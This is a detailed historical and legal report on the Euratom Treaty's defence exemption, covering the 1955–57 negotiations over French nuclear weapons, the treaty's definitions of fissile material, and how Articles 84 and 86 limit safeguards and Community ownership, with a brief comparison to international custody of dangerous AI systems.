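# The Euratom military exemption and French nuclear weapons material

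## Fissile material and what Euratom was set up to do

Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, to develop a civil nuclear industry together. They signed its treaty on 25 March 1957, and the treaty took effect on 1 January 1958. Every member state of the European Union now belongs to it. The Community has legal title to the civil plutonium and enriched uranium on its members' territory. Its supply agency has an exclusive right to conclude contracts for nuclear fuel, and its executive body, the Commission, sends inspectors into nuclear plants to check what operators do with the material.

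France, one of the Six, was also working towards a nuclear weapon. It tested its first in 1960 and has been both a nuclear-armed state and a member of Euratom ever since. The treaty gave the Community ownership of its members' fissile material, but it exempted certain material intended for defence from inspection and limited Community ownership to material subject to inspection. This exemption made it legally possible for France to make bombs from fissile material while belonging to the Community.

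Whether the military exemption looks strange depends on what one thinks Euratom was for. Under Article 1 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), its task is to help raise living standards and develop relations with other countries by creating the conditions for nuclear industries to grow quickly. Article 2 lists eight duties, most of them typical of an industrial policy: research, safety standards, investment, a regular supply of fuel, a common market in specialised equipment. Only one concerns misuse, and it obliges the Community to supervise nuclear materials so that they are not diverted from their intended purposes. The word "peaceful" occurs once in the list, in the item on relations with other countries, and no item commits the members to forgo nuclear weapons.

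### Two routes to weapons material

A fission weapon needs material in which a chain reaction can grow extremely fast. In practice that means highly enriched uranium, or plutonium separated from used reactor fuel by reprocessing.

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment means raising that share. Isotopes of the same element behave alike in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants separate them using their small difference in mass, nowadays by spinning uranium gas through long rows of centrifuges. Most power reactors run on fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapon designers want about 90 per cent.

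Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 per cent is done by the time it reaches 4 per cent. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include seven of uranium-235. To reach 4 per cent, a plant has to remove about 825 of the other atoms. To go from there to 90 per cent, it has to remove only another 167 or so. Real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, which changes the numbers but not the conclusion. A state with a plant that makes reactor fuel can therefore already do most of the work of making weapons uranium.

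Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside reactors when an atom of uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and then decays, in two steps, into plutonium-239, so every reactor with uranium fuel makes some. The plutonium stays in the intensely radioactive spent fuel until a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and chemically separates the plutonium from the leftover uranium and the waste. The separated plutonium can go into new reactor fuel or into a warhead, depending mainly on how long the fuel was in the reactor. Long irradiation builds up other plutonium isotopes that make a weapon harder to design, so operators take the fuel out early to get weapons plutonium and leave it in longer to generate cheap electricity. The same reactor can serve both purposes. Britain's first nuclear power station, Calder Hall, produced electricity for the grid and plutonium for the British weapons programme.

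An outside inspector therefore cannot tell a civil plant from a military one just by looking at the machinery. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), which Euratom inspectors have worked under since July 2025, acknowledges that some French installations, or parts of them, and certain materials are "liable to be involved in the production cycle for defence needs", so special procedures should apply there.

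### The treaty's definitions of nuclear material

If machinery is a poor guide, the law has to attach to the material. Article 197 of the consolidated treaty has three main classes:

- **Ores** are ores that contain, above an average concentration that the Council of member governments fixes, substances from which processing can yield source materials.
- **Source materials** are uranium with its natural mixture of isotopes, uranium with less uranium-235 than normal, and thorium, whether as metal, alloy, chemical compound or concentrate. The Council can add other substances that contain them in a set concentration.
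- **Special fissile materials** are plutonium-239, uranium-233 (which reactors breed from thorium), enriched uranium, and any substance with at least one of these in it. The Council can add further fissile materials by qualified majority. Source materials are expressly outside the class.

Uranium counts as enriched when its ratio of uranium-235 and uranium-233 combined to uranium-238 is greater than the natural ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238, roughly 1 to 138. There is no further threshold, so the same legal class covers uranium at 1 per cent and at 90 per cent, including the uranium in both fuel rods and bomb cores.

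For the daily work of inspection this is too coarse, and the Commission's regulation adds finer distinctions. It separates uranium below 20 per cent enrichment from uranium at 20 per cent and above. It also contains a unit called the effective kilogram, which gives more weight to material of greater strategic value. For plutonium, an effective kilogram is simply a kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, one multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment, and for natural uranium one multiplies the weight by 0.0001. The differences are large:

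| 100 kg of | Effective kilograms |
|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.01 |
| Uranium enriched to 4 per cent | 0.16 |
| Uranium enriched to 90 per cent | 81 |
| Plutonium | 100 |

Under these definitions, material can change class while it is being used. A rod of natural uranium enters a reactor as source material and comes out containing plutonium-239, which is special fissile material under the wording of Article 197. Community ownership covers only special fissile materials, so the Community's title to the contents of the rod begins inside the reactor. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that weapon makers use to boost the yield of a warhead, is in none of the three classes.

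### The Commission, the Supply Agency and Community ownership

Euratom had its own Commission until 1967, when the member states merged it with the executives of the other European Communities. The merged body, now called the European Commission, has done the Euratom Commission's work since then.

The Euratom Supply Agency works under the Commission, which appoints its head and can veto its decisions. The treaty gives the Agency a right of option, which means that every producer of ores, source materials or special fissile materials in the Community must, with some exceptions, offer them to the Agency before using, transferring or storing them. Users tell the Agency what they need and how they intend to use it. The Agency may not favour one user over another because of the intended use, unless that use is unlawful or breaks a condition set by an outside supplier. These powers are strong on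 paper, but the Agency describes its mission more modestly, as a regular and equitable supply of nuclear materials for all users. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *EURATOM* (2015), a reference entry on the organisation, likewise lists expertise, advice and market monitoring among the Agency's tasks under its 2008 statute.

Community ownership also means less than the term suggests. Holders keep possession of special fissile material that they have properly acquired, and have an unlimited right to use and consume it so long as they meet their obligations under the treaty. The Agency records the material's value in an account in the Community's name, but the holder bears any gain or loss in that value.

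Euratom controls nuclear material mainly through safeguards, the declarations, accounts and inspections by which an outside body checks that people use the material as they declared. The method is essentially bookkeeping. Each operator declares the technical characteristics of its plant and keeps records for one or more "material balance areas", zones in which it can measure everything that enters and leaves. If an area held 500 kilograms at the last physical count and has since received 80 and shipped 60, the books show 520. If a new count finds 519.4, the missing 0.6 kilograms is "material unaccounted for", and someone has to decide whether the cause is measurement error, a loss in the pipes or theft. According to the UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Factsheet Euratom Safeguards Inspections*, Commission staff run operators' electronic declarations through automated checks and match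 transfers of material, and inspectors physically verify the inventory and flow of material.

Inspectors have a right of access at all times to the places, data and people they need for their inspections. If an operator resists, the Commission can ask the President of the Court of Justice for an order, and the President must rule within three days. The Commission can also punish companies directly, with sanctions that range from a warning, through up to four months under an outside administrator, to taking the material away. Kilb (2015), in *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)*, calls the Commission's legal powers extraordinary and traces them to the supranational character of European integration, in contrast to classic international organisations. Kilb was writing from inside Euratom, but the description seems fair based on the text of the treaty.

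### Euratom safeguards and IAEA safeguards

Kilb is contrasting Euratom with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body in Vienna that inspects nuclear material worldwide. The two organisations' inspectors are looking for different things, although they often visit the same plants and count the same material.

Under Article 77 of the Euratom Treaty, the Commission must satisfy itself that users do not divert nuclear material from the uses they declared. A company that declares uranium for a research reactor and then uses it in a power station has diverted it under Euratom law, although nobody has made a weapon. Article 77 alone gives no ground for objecting when a holder declares a military use and carries it out. IAEA safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, verify that states without nuclear weapons do not turn nuclear energy from peaceful uses to weapons,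 so a state that truthfully declared a bomb programme would be admitting a breach.

The Irish parliamentary record of 30 April 1997 (Oireachtas, 1997) sets out this division of labour. It states that extending Euratom's powers further into preventing the use of nuclear energy for weapons would need the agreement of all member states, and that preventing diversion to weapons is the whole purpose of the regime built on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and IAEA safeguards.

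When the European Commission (2025) announced its new regulation, it described Article 77 as requiring it to ensure that nobody diverts "civil nuclear materials" from their intended uses. The word "civil" does not appear in Article 77; it is an interpretation that governments and the Commission spent years arguing about. It may well describe what the inspectors cover, and the Court of Justice held in 2005 that the treaty does not apply to military uses at all.

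### Two classes of state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, eleven years after the Euratom Treaty. Article IX, in the text published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The No More Hiroshima & Nagasaki Museum lists the five that qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Any other state that joins the treaty does so as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

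The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help other states acquire them. Non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or receive them, and must accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The treaty does not require the five to accept safeguards. *BREXATOM* (2019), a paper on Britain's departure from Euratom, explains this omission by the treaty's main purpose, which was to stop "horizontal" proliferation, the spread of weapons to countries that did not have them. All parties also undertake in Article VI to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the article sets no deadline and provides for no inspections.

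France did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. It signed a safeguards agreement with Euratom and the IAEA in July 1978, although the treaty would not have required one even if France had been a party. That agreement entered into force in 1981. The Community's non-nuclear-weapon states have a separate agreement with the IAEA, in force since February 1977. The Commission's regulation now lists 26 of these states and defines "nuclear-weapon Member State" as France alone. A German enrichment plant is therefore subject to both sets of checks, on declared use and on weapons, while French material in the defence cycle may be subject to neither.

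Both arrangements are also hard to change without the consent of the states they favour. An amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty needs the vote of every nuclear-weapon state that is party to the treaty. Under Article 85 of the Euratom Treaty, governments can adapt the safeguards procedures only by a unanimous vote in the Council, where France has a seat.

### The question Euratom raises

In this report, a custodian is a body that owns, holds or controls something dangerous on behalf of several states. Euratom is one of the few that are old enough to have a track record. Can a civilian custodian work when its most powerful members keep their military material outside it? The question now also applies to artificial intelligence, because legislators have included military exemptions in AI laws and some writers want an international custodian for the most dangerous AI systems.

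The Six never gave Euratom the job of preventing nuclear weapons, so a French bomb is not in itself a failure of the system they designed. A more useful test of that system is whether inspectors can still vouch for the civil material when civil and military work share plants and suppliers. That depends on who decides when material becomes military, and on whether anyone outside the government can check the decision. If the state alone decides and nobody checks, it can exempt as much material as it wants.

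The best defence of the exemption is that without it France might have stayed out of Euratom altogether, or accepted only a much weaker treaty, and its civil reactors might then have had no outside inspectors for decades. Whether that was the real choice in 1957 depends on what happened in the negotiations.

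## How the exemption was negotiated, 1955–1957

In August 1954 the French National Assembly rejected the European Defence Community, a treaty that would have merged the armies of the Six. In October governments agreed on a replacement, the Paris Agreements, which ended the occupation of West Germany and let it rearm inside NATO and the Western European Union, a defence pact that included Britain. As part of that settlement West Germany gave up making nuclear weapons. In the Euratom talks, French ministers could point out that their parliament had already rejected one European treaty, and German ministers could point out that France had not made the same sacrifice on nuclear weapons.

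### Monnet's plan and the French atomic establishment

The idea of an atomic community came mainly from Jean Monnet, the French official who then headed the European Coal and Steel Community. According to Loth's *60 Years ago*, Monnet wanted both cheap energy, to make Europe less dependent on imported oil, and continued supervision of West Germany's civil nuclear industry, which had become legal when the occupation ended. He passed the proposal to Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, who put it to his French, German and Italian colleagues in April 1955. In June the six foreign ministers met at Messina in Sicily and handed the question to a committee of experts, which Spaak went on to chair.

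The committee's mandate covered only peaceful uses and did not settle whether a member could also make nuclear weapons. Monnet wanted to rule this out. He gathered about a hundred political figures into an Action Committee for the United States of Europe, whose members pledged to press their governments and parliaments to renounce atomic weapons and to place all atomic production under a supranational authority.

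According to Deschamps, in *Euratom and France's military plans*, the leaders of the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the French atomic energy agency, at first feared that Euratom would force them to hand French scientific advances to the other five countries. The agency's head, Pierre Guillaumat, was among those who put the military programme first. They came to support Euratom because France needed more and more enriched uranium, which the United States sold only in small quantities, at a high price and at an enrichment too low for weapons. A European community might help to pay for an enrichment plant and for power stations, and France could move the money it saved on the civil programme to the military one. Edgar Faure, who became prime minister in February 1955, supported the atomic community on that basis. Weapons would stay a national matter, and Loth adds that the French wanted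 the joint plant to secure enriched uranium for them.

In his memoirs, *Combats inachevés* (1969), Spaak recalls that Antoine Pinay, the French foreign minister, took him aside at a conference at Noordwijk in the autumn of 1955. Pinay told him that the French parliament would never pass the treaty if it stood in the way of France's military development. Félix Gaillard, who led the French delegation, confirmed this.

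The French government was less united than this suggests. CVCE, an archive on European integration at the University of Luxembourg, describes a French foreign ministry memorandum of 23 January 1956 on what France stood to gain by concentrating, with its partners, on peaceful and civilian uses. The next day the defence minister, General Pierre Billotte, wrote to Faure and Pinay to warn them against Monnet's plan. His main concern in the top secret *Letter from Pierre Gaston Billotte to Edgar Faure* (1956) was dependence. He argued that if France renounced nuclear weapons while America, Britain and the Soviet Union went on making them, it would rely entirely on its allies and have little influence on their decisions. The nuclear powers might even spare each other's territory and fight the war in other countries. Yet Billotte was defending only the option to build a bomb, and admitted that a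 decision on whether to do so was "not even imminent".

### The German objection

Bonn objected on the principle that Euratom should treat its members alike. Deschamps describes two worries. France could use the secrecy that a weapons programme needs as an excuse to escape the inspections and exchanges of data that its partners had to accept. The partners, by sharing costs and knowledge, would also be helping French military research whether they wanted to or not, and West Germany would be doing so while giving up nuclear weapons of its own.

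The Germans had read the French position correctly. Billotte told his colleagues that Monnet's version of Euratom would cost France "the essential advantage that we have over Germany" under the Paris Agreements. He also argued that if a general ban on atomic weapons never came, France would have to take back its renunciation, and nobody could easily stop Germany from taking back its own. This second argument was more serious than an appeal to national pride, because on this view the inequality was useful to everyone who wanted Germany to stay without the bomb. It did not answer the German point about inspections, though, since a state can keep the right to make weapons and still tell its partners how much material it uses for them.

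The other partners did not favour a French bomb either, and according to Spaak they wanted to ban all military use of atomic energy.

West Germany was also lukewarm about Euratom itself. Franz Josef Strauss, the minister for atomic questions, preferred to work with the Americans and the British, who were far ahead technically. Ludwig Erhard, the economics minister, disliked the other proposed project, the Common Market. In February 1956, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer made the two projects a package. Loth explains that Adenauer feared the French would accept Euratom and then reject the Common Market for good. From then on, a dispute over French nuclear weapons could also block the Common Market.

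### Spaak's moratorium

Spaak sought a compromise in a personal letter to the other five foreign ministers, the *Lettre de Paul-Henri Spaak aux ministres des Affaires étrangères* (1956), dated 26 April 1956. His memoirs give the date as 24 April. Deschamps places the proposal in May 1955, but that cannot be right, because the Messina conference that set up Spaak's committee did not meet until 1–3 June 1955, according to Loth.

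He wrote it under attack. The French press had begun a campaign like the one against the European Defence Community, and the Gaullist politician Michel Debré had accused Spaak in print of digging France's grave. Spaak later said that he had acted against his own convictions. What he proposed was still demanding:

- For a set period, whose length he left blank, the members would not make nuclear weapons, whether strategic bombs or tactical shells. If circumstances changed, only a unanimous Council could release them. They could still receive weapons from other countries.
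- After that period, a member could make nuclear weapons only with the agreement of at least two others.
- Euratom would supply the fuel for any weapons programme approved in this way, under the same rules and controls as for every other use.
- In a shortage, a weapons programme could get an extra share of the common stock only by unanimous vote. Otherwise Euratom would divide the stock by civil need, and the state would have to take its bomb material out of its own civil allotment.

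The third point matters most for Euratom as a custodian. Spaak would have let France build a bomb eventually, but with inspectors tracking the material. The system rested on Euratom's priority in buying material and on watertight control of its use. He warned the ministers that if some members were free to use material for military purposes, the system might be ineffective and therefore useless.

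### The French reading

Guy Mollet, the Socialist leader, had become prime minister at the end of January. By joining Monnet's Action Committee, he had endorsed the renunciation that alarmed Billotte, but he abandoned it within six months of taking office. His government had no majority of its own and included a Gaullist minister, Jacques Chaban-Delmas. Mollet also needed votes for Euratom from deputies who cared about national independence.

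Mollet was also under pressure from his new defence minister, Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury, whose position had hardened that spring. In March 1956 Bourgès-Maunoury had told Mollet that he could imagine a conditional renunciation until the end of 1958, if it covered manufacture but not research. By 22 June, in his *Note from Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury to Christian Pineau* (1956), he was telling the new foreign minister that even a temporary renunciation was dangerous.

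He gave two reasons, the first of which was American policy. He believed that the great powers wanted a monopoly of nuclear weapons and meant to get it by controlling raw materials and the use of fissile material. If France let Euratom become its only supplier during a moratorium, it would find itself at the end "bound by a web of international agreements". The second reason was technical. France would be able to open its own pilot enrichment plant from January 1957. A moratorium would delay the national plant for as long as it lasted and leave France dependent on uranium from the United States or a joint European plant, in both cases subject to conditions. This is a good argument about lock-in, and it explains why he placed so little value on Spaak's offer of eventual freedom. He asked for a right to make weapons at any time and for permission to use any ore or fuel for them, including what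 came through the Supply Agency. If the partners would not let France use the output of joint plants for weapons, he wanted France to be free to run a separate national production chain.

In early July the government put Euratom to the National Assembly. It stated expressly that France kept open the possibility of making its own weapons, and it offered opponents of the bomb a moratorium of four or five years on tests, which Loth calls "rather theoretical". The Assembly voted by 332 to 181 to continue the negotiations. An army journal published the defence minister's case in August, as *Position de Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury sur l'utilisation militaire de l'énergie nucléaire* (1956), so that officers would know exactly what France had and had not promised. Spaak's proposal had shrunk a good deal in translation:

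| | Spaak's letter, April 1956 | The French reading, summer 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Making nuclear weapons | Test explosions; research and preparation for a test go on |
| For how long | A set period, length left open | Four years |
| What happens afterwards | Manufacture only with the agreement of two other members | Freedom to resume after "simple consultation" |

Bourgès-Maunoury told the deputies that France would not lose a minute during the four-year renunciation if it put enough money into research and preparation, because the pace of the programme depended on how fast France could make plutonium. The secretariat of the treaty conference in Brussels likewise observed, in the *Note sur les usages militaires de l'énergie atomique* (1957) from the CVCE archive, that the length of the renunciation matched the time France needed to make an explosion technically possible.

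In his *Lettre de Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury à Guy Mollet* (1956), written on 10 October ahead of talks between Mollet and Adenauer, the defence minister still urged Mollet not to commit himself on the date of the first test. The minister expected the test at the end of 1959 or the beginning of 1960. Four years counted from the treaty's entry into force in January 1958 would have run until the end of 1961, well after the expected test date.

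The same letter shows that the French disagreed among themselves about how to get the exemption. Their delegation wanted to leave military matters out of the draft. Bourgès-Maunoury thought this was a mistake because military needs affected almost every chapter, including those on supply, patents and secret knowledge, safeguards, and health protection. If France settled the civil clauses first and raised its military needs later, it would have to reopen agreements that had been difficult to reach. He wanted each general clause either to leave weapons work unhindered or to include an exception for it.

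He was more accommodating on safeguards than one might expect. France would declare the quantities of fissile material it used for military purposes and any depleted material it returned to the civil economy. It would not accept inspection of how it processed the material, which could reveal how it made the weapons. France would also follow Euratom's health standards, with French inspectors inside military sites and common rules on waste that reached the air, water and soil outside them. This was much less than Spaak wanted, but Euratom would still have known how much material was leaving the civil side and how much was coming back.

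### Suez and Adenauer's concession

The foreign ministers met in Paris on 20 and 21 October and failed to agree, chiefly because the German delegation, which included Strauss and Erhard, refused to accept a shorter working week as part of the Common Market. Spaak thought the whole project was close to collapse.

Adenauer rescued the negotiations by going to Paris. He decided on 3 November to make the trip and kept to the plan even though France and Britain were attacking Egypt to reverse the nationalisation of the Suez Canal. He was with Mollet on 6 November when news came that Britain had given in to American pressure for a ceasefire. The experts had prepared a compromise on the Common Market, and the two leaders accepted it without further discussion.

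At the same meeting, Loth reports, Adenauer conceded in principle that Euratom would exercise no control functions in the military field. In return, Mollet made a concession on the Community's supply monopoly, which the Germans disliked. Users could obtain material elsewhere if the Community failed to deliver enough or offered it only on improper terms.

Deschamps dates the concession to January 1957 and describes it as a narrower agreement to exempt facilities involved in a member's national defence from supervision. The evidence for November 1956 is stronger. Spaak remembered a settlement between heads of government at the end of 1956. The Wilson Center's *Note by the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs on Economic Cooperation*, dated 9 November 1956, credits Adenauer's visit with helping to resolve the outstanding Euratom issues. Perhaps the principle dates from November and its application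 to particular plants from January.

Deschamps holds that the humiliation of Suez convinced French leaders they needed the bomb as soon as possible. Suez also made European unity more attractive in Paris, because the two superpowers had just forced France to retreat and the canal crisis had put its oil at risk. Mollet used both reactions to sell the treaties. The French demand predated the crisis, as the Assembly had voted on the military option in July, two weeks before Egypt nationalised the canal. In November, Adenauer came to need the talks to succeed more than he needed to win the argument about equal treatment. He had worried since the summer that Washington might cut its troops in Europe and come to terms with Moscow without consulting the Europeans.

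By February the principle was hardly in dispute. The secretariat noted that nobody still thought of asking France to renounce nuclear weapons permanently, and it expected the Six to begin military cooperation after a suitable interval. As a sign of this, it cited the French defence minister's recent invitation to his German counterpart to visit a missile centre in the Algerian desert. If German ministers were beginning to think they might one day join the French programme, that too would have weakened their objection.

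The officials also wrote that they had drafted the whole text to apply to both military and peaceful uses, with special provisions where secrecy required them. They considered adding an article to say this openly but decided that it was politically wiser to leave it out. Their account is hard to reconcile with the treaty's later history.

### The American position and the fight over ownership

The United States supported Euratom but opposed a French bomb. According to CVCE's overview of the talks, the Americans favoured an atomic community, especially if it kept to peaceful uses and advanced European integration, but opposed both France's military programme and an independent European nuclear force. Elli writes in *A politically-tinted rationality* that the US government gave an "enthusiastic welcome" to the experts planning Euratom's power programme when they visited Washington in early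 1957.

American pressure had the most effect on enrichment. France had hoped since 1955 for a joint European enrichment plant. According to Loth, Washington made France's already reluctant partners more reluctant to build one because it was determined to prevent an independent French nuclear force. The plan failed, so France got its legal exemption but not the shared plant that was supposed to make the exemption cheap. Neither Loth nor CVCE mentions an American demand that France renounce weapons in return for support for the treaty. Washington seems to have used the supply of material as leverage and left the legal text to the Europeans.

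It did affect the text on one point, ownership. A week after their meeting, Mollet sent Adenauer a message, which survives in the *Telegram from Maurice Faure to Maurice Couve de Murville* (1956). He wrote that Europe would need large amounts of American fissile material, and that the Americans would let Euratom inspect it in their place only if Euratom's rules matched those in Britain and the United States, which meant exclusive Community ownership. The alternative was inspection by Washington, or by a United Nations agency in which the Soviet Union and the Arab countries had a say. In October the foreign ministers had settled for vaguer "sui generis" rights, which Mollet thought clearly insufficient. Monnet also used the American argument with Adenauer and persuaded him.

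The French government insisted on keeping its weapons material away from Euratom, yet it also pressed hardest for Euratom to own all fissile material. The conference secretariat noted this oddity in the *Note sur la propriété des matières fissiles dans l'Euratom* (1957), also in the CVCE archive. It pointed out that a French test would blow up Community property, and someone would have to compensate the Community. Once the armed forces took French bombs into service, the Community would no longer control the material it owned inside them. The officials still thought there was a strong case for Community ownership, because technical progress might soon make any particular system of inspection useless, and ownership would still give the Community a legal basis for controlling the material. The German Social Democrats had also made Community ownership their condition for supporting Euratom.

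### Would there have been a treaty without the exemption?

French leaders said throughout that the Assembly would never ratify a treaty that denied France the bomb. There are good reasons to believe them, even though the claim also strengthened their bargaining position. The Assembly had rejected the defence treaty in 1954. Gaillard, who repeated the warning to Spaak, was one of Euratom's most energetic promoters and had nothing to gain from inventing obstacles to it. On 9 July 1957 the Assembly approved the two Rome treaties by 342 votes to 239, so 52 deputies changing sides would have defeated them. A treaty that permanently renounced the bomb, with the Gaullists and the army campaigning against it, could easily have lost that many.

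The link to the Common Market made the threat stronger. Adenauer had insisted on the package so that France could not accept Euratom and reject the rest, but it also meant that letting Euratom fail over French weapons would put the Common Market at risk. CVCE's *The failure of Euratom* records that France had told its partners Euratom was its priority, which made a refusal on Euratom look more final. The French foreign minister, Christian Pineau, later described Euratom as a smokescreen that hid the Common Market from French opponents. If so, Mollet's government had more to lose from a breakdown than it admitted, and Adenauer may have had more room to bargain than he used.

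The exemption may not have needed to be as wide as the one Adenauer conceded. Permanent renunciation was probably impossible, and so was Spaak's rule that two partners must consent, once Bourgès-Maunoury had turned against it. But on 10 October Bourgès-Maunoury was willing to declare how much fissile material went into military use and how much came back. Four weeks later Adenauer agreed that Euratom would have no military control functions. The French offer was in an internal letter, and he may never have heard of it. A treaty requiring those declarations would have let France build its bomb and keep its manufacturing secrets, and the Assembly seems unlikely to have rejected it when the defence minister was ready to accept them.

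## What the treaty text exempts and what it leaves covered

In November 1956 Adenauer conceded that Euratom would have no control functions in the military field, but the treaty that the Six signed in March 1957 contains no such provision. One paragraph in the safeguards chapter exempts certain defence material from inspection at certain stages, and a clause in the ownership chapter excludes the same material from Community ownership. Read literally, these two provisions exempt a good deal less than Adenauer conceded. The Court of Justice held in 2005 that military uses fall entirely outside the treaty, but the provisions remain the governments' own attempt to define the point at which civil material becomes military.

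### Weapons work is lawful under the treaty

The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* does not forbid a member to make nuclear weapons, and several of its articles protect a member that does. Article 77 has the Commission check material only against its declared use, and Article 52 bars the Supply Agency from discriminating by intended use. Article 61 obliges the Agency to meet every order unless a legal or material obstacle prevents it. If the Agency cannot fill all the orders, Article 60 requires it to divide the supply in proportion to them. A warhead programme therefore has the same claim on supplies as a power station, whereas Spaak's proposal of April 1956 would normally have put civil needs first in a shortage.

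The first paragraph of Article 84 bars inspectors, like the Agency, from discriminating on grounds of intended use. The second paragraph confines their powers to the purposes of the safeguards chapter. An inspector therefore has nothing to report merely because a plant's declared customer is the army.

Mathijsen, then a legal adviser at Euratom, called this "conformity-control" in *Problems Connected with the Creation of Euratom*, written in 1961. Gorove (1966), in *Controls Over Atoms-For-Peace*, found only two cases in which a move from peaceful to military use would break the rules. In one, the user has declared a peaceful use and switches without notifying anyone. In the other, the Community has promised a foreign government or an international organisation that the material will stay in peaceful use.

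The second case limits a weapons programme. Article 52 lets the Agency refuse a use that breaks an outside supplier's conditions, and Article 77 obliges the Commission to ensure that users comply with those conditions. If the United States delivers uranium for peaceful use only, a French buyer cannot lawfully put it in a bomb, but uranium from a French mine carries no such condition.

The American lawyer Vassanelli (1969) pointed out in *Euratom: Critical Review of Selected Regulatory Functions* that a state would apparently also be in breach if it declared a military use and then quietly burned the material in a power station.

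### The two situations in Article 84

The defence exemption is the third paragraph of Article 84. It concerns materials "intended to meet defence requirements", and it keeps safeguards off them in two situations:

- while they are "in the course of being specially processed for this purpose"
- after that processing, when they are "placed or stored in a military establishment" in accordance with an operational plan.

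Material must therefore be intended for defence to be exempt, but that intention is not enough. Plutonium that a government has earmarked for warheads but still keeps in a civil store is not exempt, because it is neither being specially processed for defence nor held in a military establishment after such processing. Inspectors may count it, and the rule against discrimination means they should treat it exactly like the other plutonium in the store.

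The paragraph exempts materials and does not mention plants, so if one building holds both civil and military plutonium, the civil plutonium stays under safeguards. The text does not name France, so the exemption is open to every member. This gave West Germany formal equality, though it had already given up making the nuclear weapons that would have made the exemption useful.

The wording leaves a great deal open. Vassanelli complained that Article 84 does not fix the moment at which special preparation begins or ends. He thought that scientific experts might be able to settle it, but that they might equally disagree. At least three answers seem possible:

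- Special processing begins when a workshop starts to turn the plutonium into metal and shape it for a warhead.
- It begins earlier, when the material enters any plant or production line that works only for the armed forces.
- It begins in the reactor, when the operator takes the fuel out early in order to get weapons plutonium.

On the last answer, a decision to use material for weapons is enough to exempt it, so weapons plutonium would never come under safeguards. A defence ministry would have good reasons to prefer this answer, because anyone who knows how much plutonium a state has set aside can estimate how many warheads it could build. But it is hard to reconcile with the text. If the decision were enough, the drafters would not have needed to mention special processing. Separating plutonium from spent fuel is also much the same job for an electricity company as for an army, so it is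 hard to call it special when it happens in a shared plant. For a plant that a state builds only to make weapons material, the second answer is at least as natural as the first.

The English translation has also changed, from "specially prepared" in the version Vassanelli quoted in 1969 to "specially processed" in the consolidated text. "Prepared" is arguably the wider word, since one can prepare material for a use by setting it aside.

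The phrase "defence requirements" is also unclear. Vassanelli asked whether it covered all military uses or only defensive ones. He dismissed the second reading as absurd, because inspection would then depend on whether a state called its bombs defensive or offensive. Naval reactors are a harder case, because submarine fuel serves the armed forces but is not a weapon.

In December 1957, the same year the Euratom Treaty was signed, governments signed a convention on security control for the nuclear agency of the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, a wider group of Western European states. According to Gorove, the convention's definition of military purpose included the use of special fissile material in weapons and excluded its use in reactors for electricity, heat or propulsion. A definition was therefore evidently possible, but according to Vassanelli, the Euratom Treaty lacks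 one for political reasons, because its members had to leave questions unanswered to get a text they could all accept.

Vassanelli's last two questions are whether safeguards apply to finished weapons material stored in a military depot without an operational plan, and whether they apply again once the material leaves the depot. On a literal reading of the treaty, the answer to both is yes. He nevertheless concluded that, in practice, the Community's authority to inspect ended where military uses began.

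### Who decides whether material qualifies

Article 84 does not name anyone to decide whether a particular batch of material is exempt, but the safeguards chapter provides a way to settle disputes. If an operator refuses to let an inspector into a room, claiming that it holds defence material in special processing, the Commission must ask the President of the Court of Justice for an order under Article 81. If delay is dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and submit it to the President afterwards. Under Article 82, the Commission can respond to infringements that inspectors report by issuing a directive to the state concerned. If the state ignores the directive, the Commission can go directly to the Court.

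Judges have the final say on what Article 84 means, but it is harder to establish the facts they need to apply it. To rule on whether a room is exempt, the President of the Court of Justice would have to know what was in it, and an inspector could find out only by looking at what the state claims a right to hide. A government that claims the exemption is therefore in a strong position even where its legal case is weak.

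Even with these gaps, Euratom's controls were unusually broad. Gorove notes that in the mid-1960s the IAEA's controls applied mainly to projects the agency had assisted, while Euratom's applied to all its members' nuclear undertakings outside the exemption. Mathijsen adds that the Euratom system was compulsory and automatic, and that the United States, Britain and Canada had agreed, against their usual policy, to let Euratom alone control what they supplied. Gorove still drew a pessimistic lesson for disarmament, writing that even close allies with similar institutions and shared economic interests had accepted controls only where these did not affect vital national security.

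### How material leaves Community ownership

The ownership chapter never mentions defence. Article 86 opens without qualification: "Special fissile materials shall be the property of the Community." Its second sentence defines this right as covering special fissile materials that a member state, person or company produces or imports and that "are subject to the safeguards" of the treaty.

Article 84 bars safeguards on defence material that is being specially processed or is held in a military store under an operational plan. Article 86 gives the Community ownership only of material that is subject to safeguards, so the Community does not own material in either of those situations. Article 91 leaves the ownership of anything not vested in the Community to the law of each member state. French law therefore determines who owns the plutonium in a French warhead.

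The second sentence of Article 86 is naturally read as limiting the Community's right of ownership, because it states how far that right "shall extend". Mathijsen read it that way in 1961, and wrote that Euratom's property rights end where its power to control ends. The first sentence contains no exception, so one could argue that it gives the Community title to all special fissile material, including material in bombs, and that the second sentence merely confirms that imports are covered. But on that reading, the words about safeguards would have no effect.

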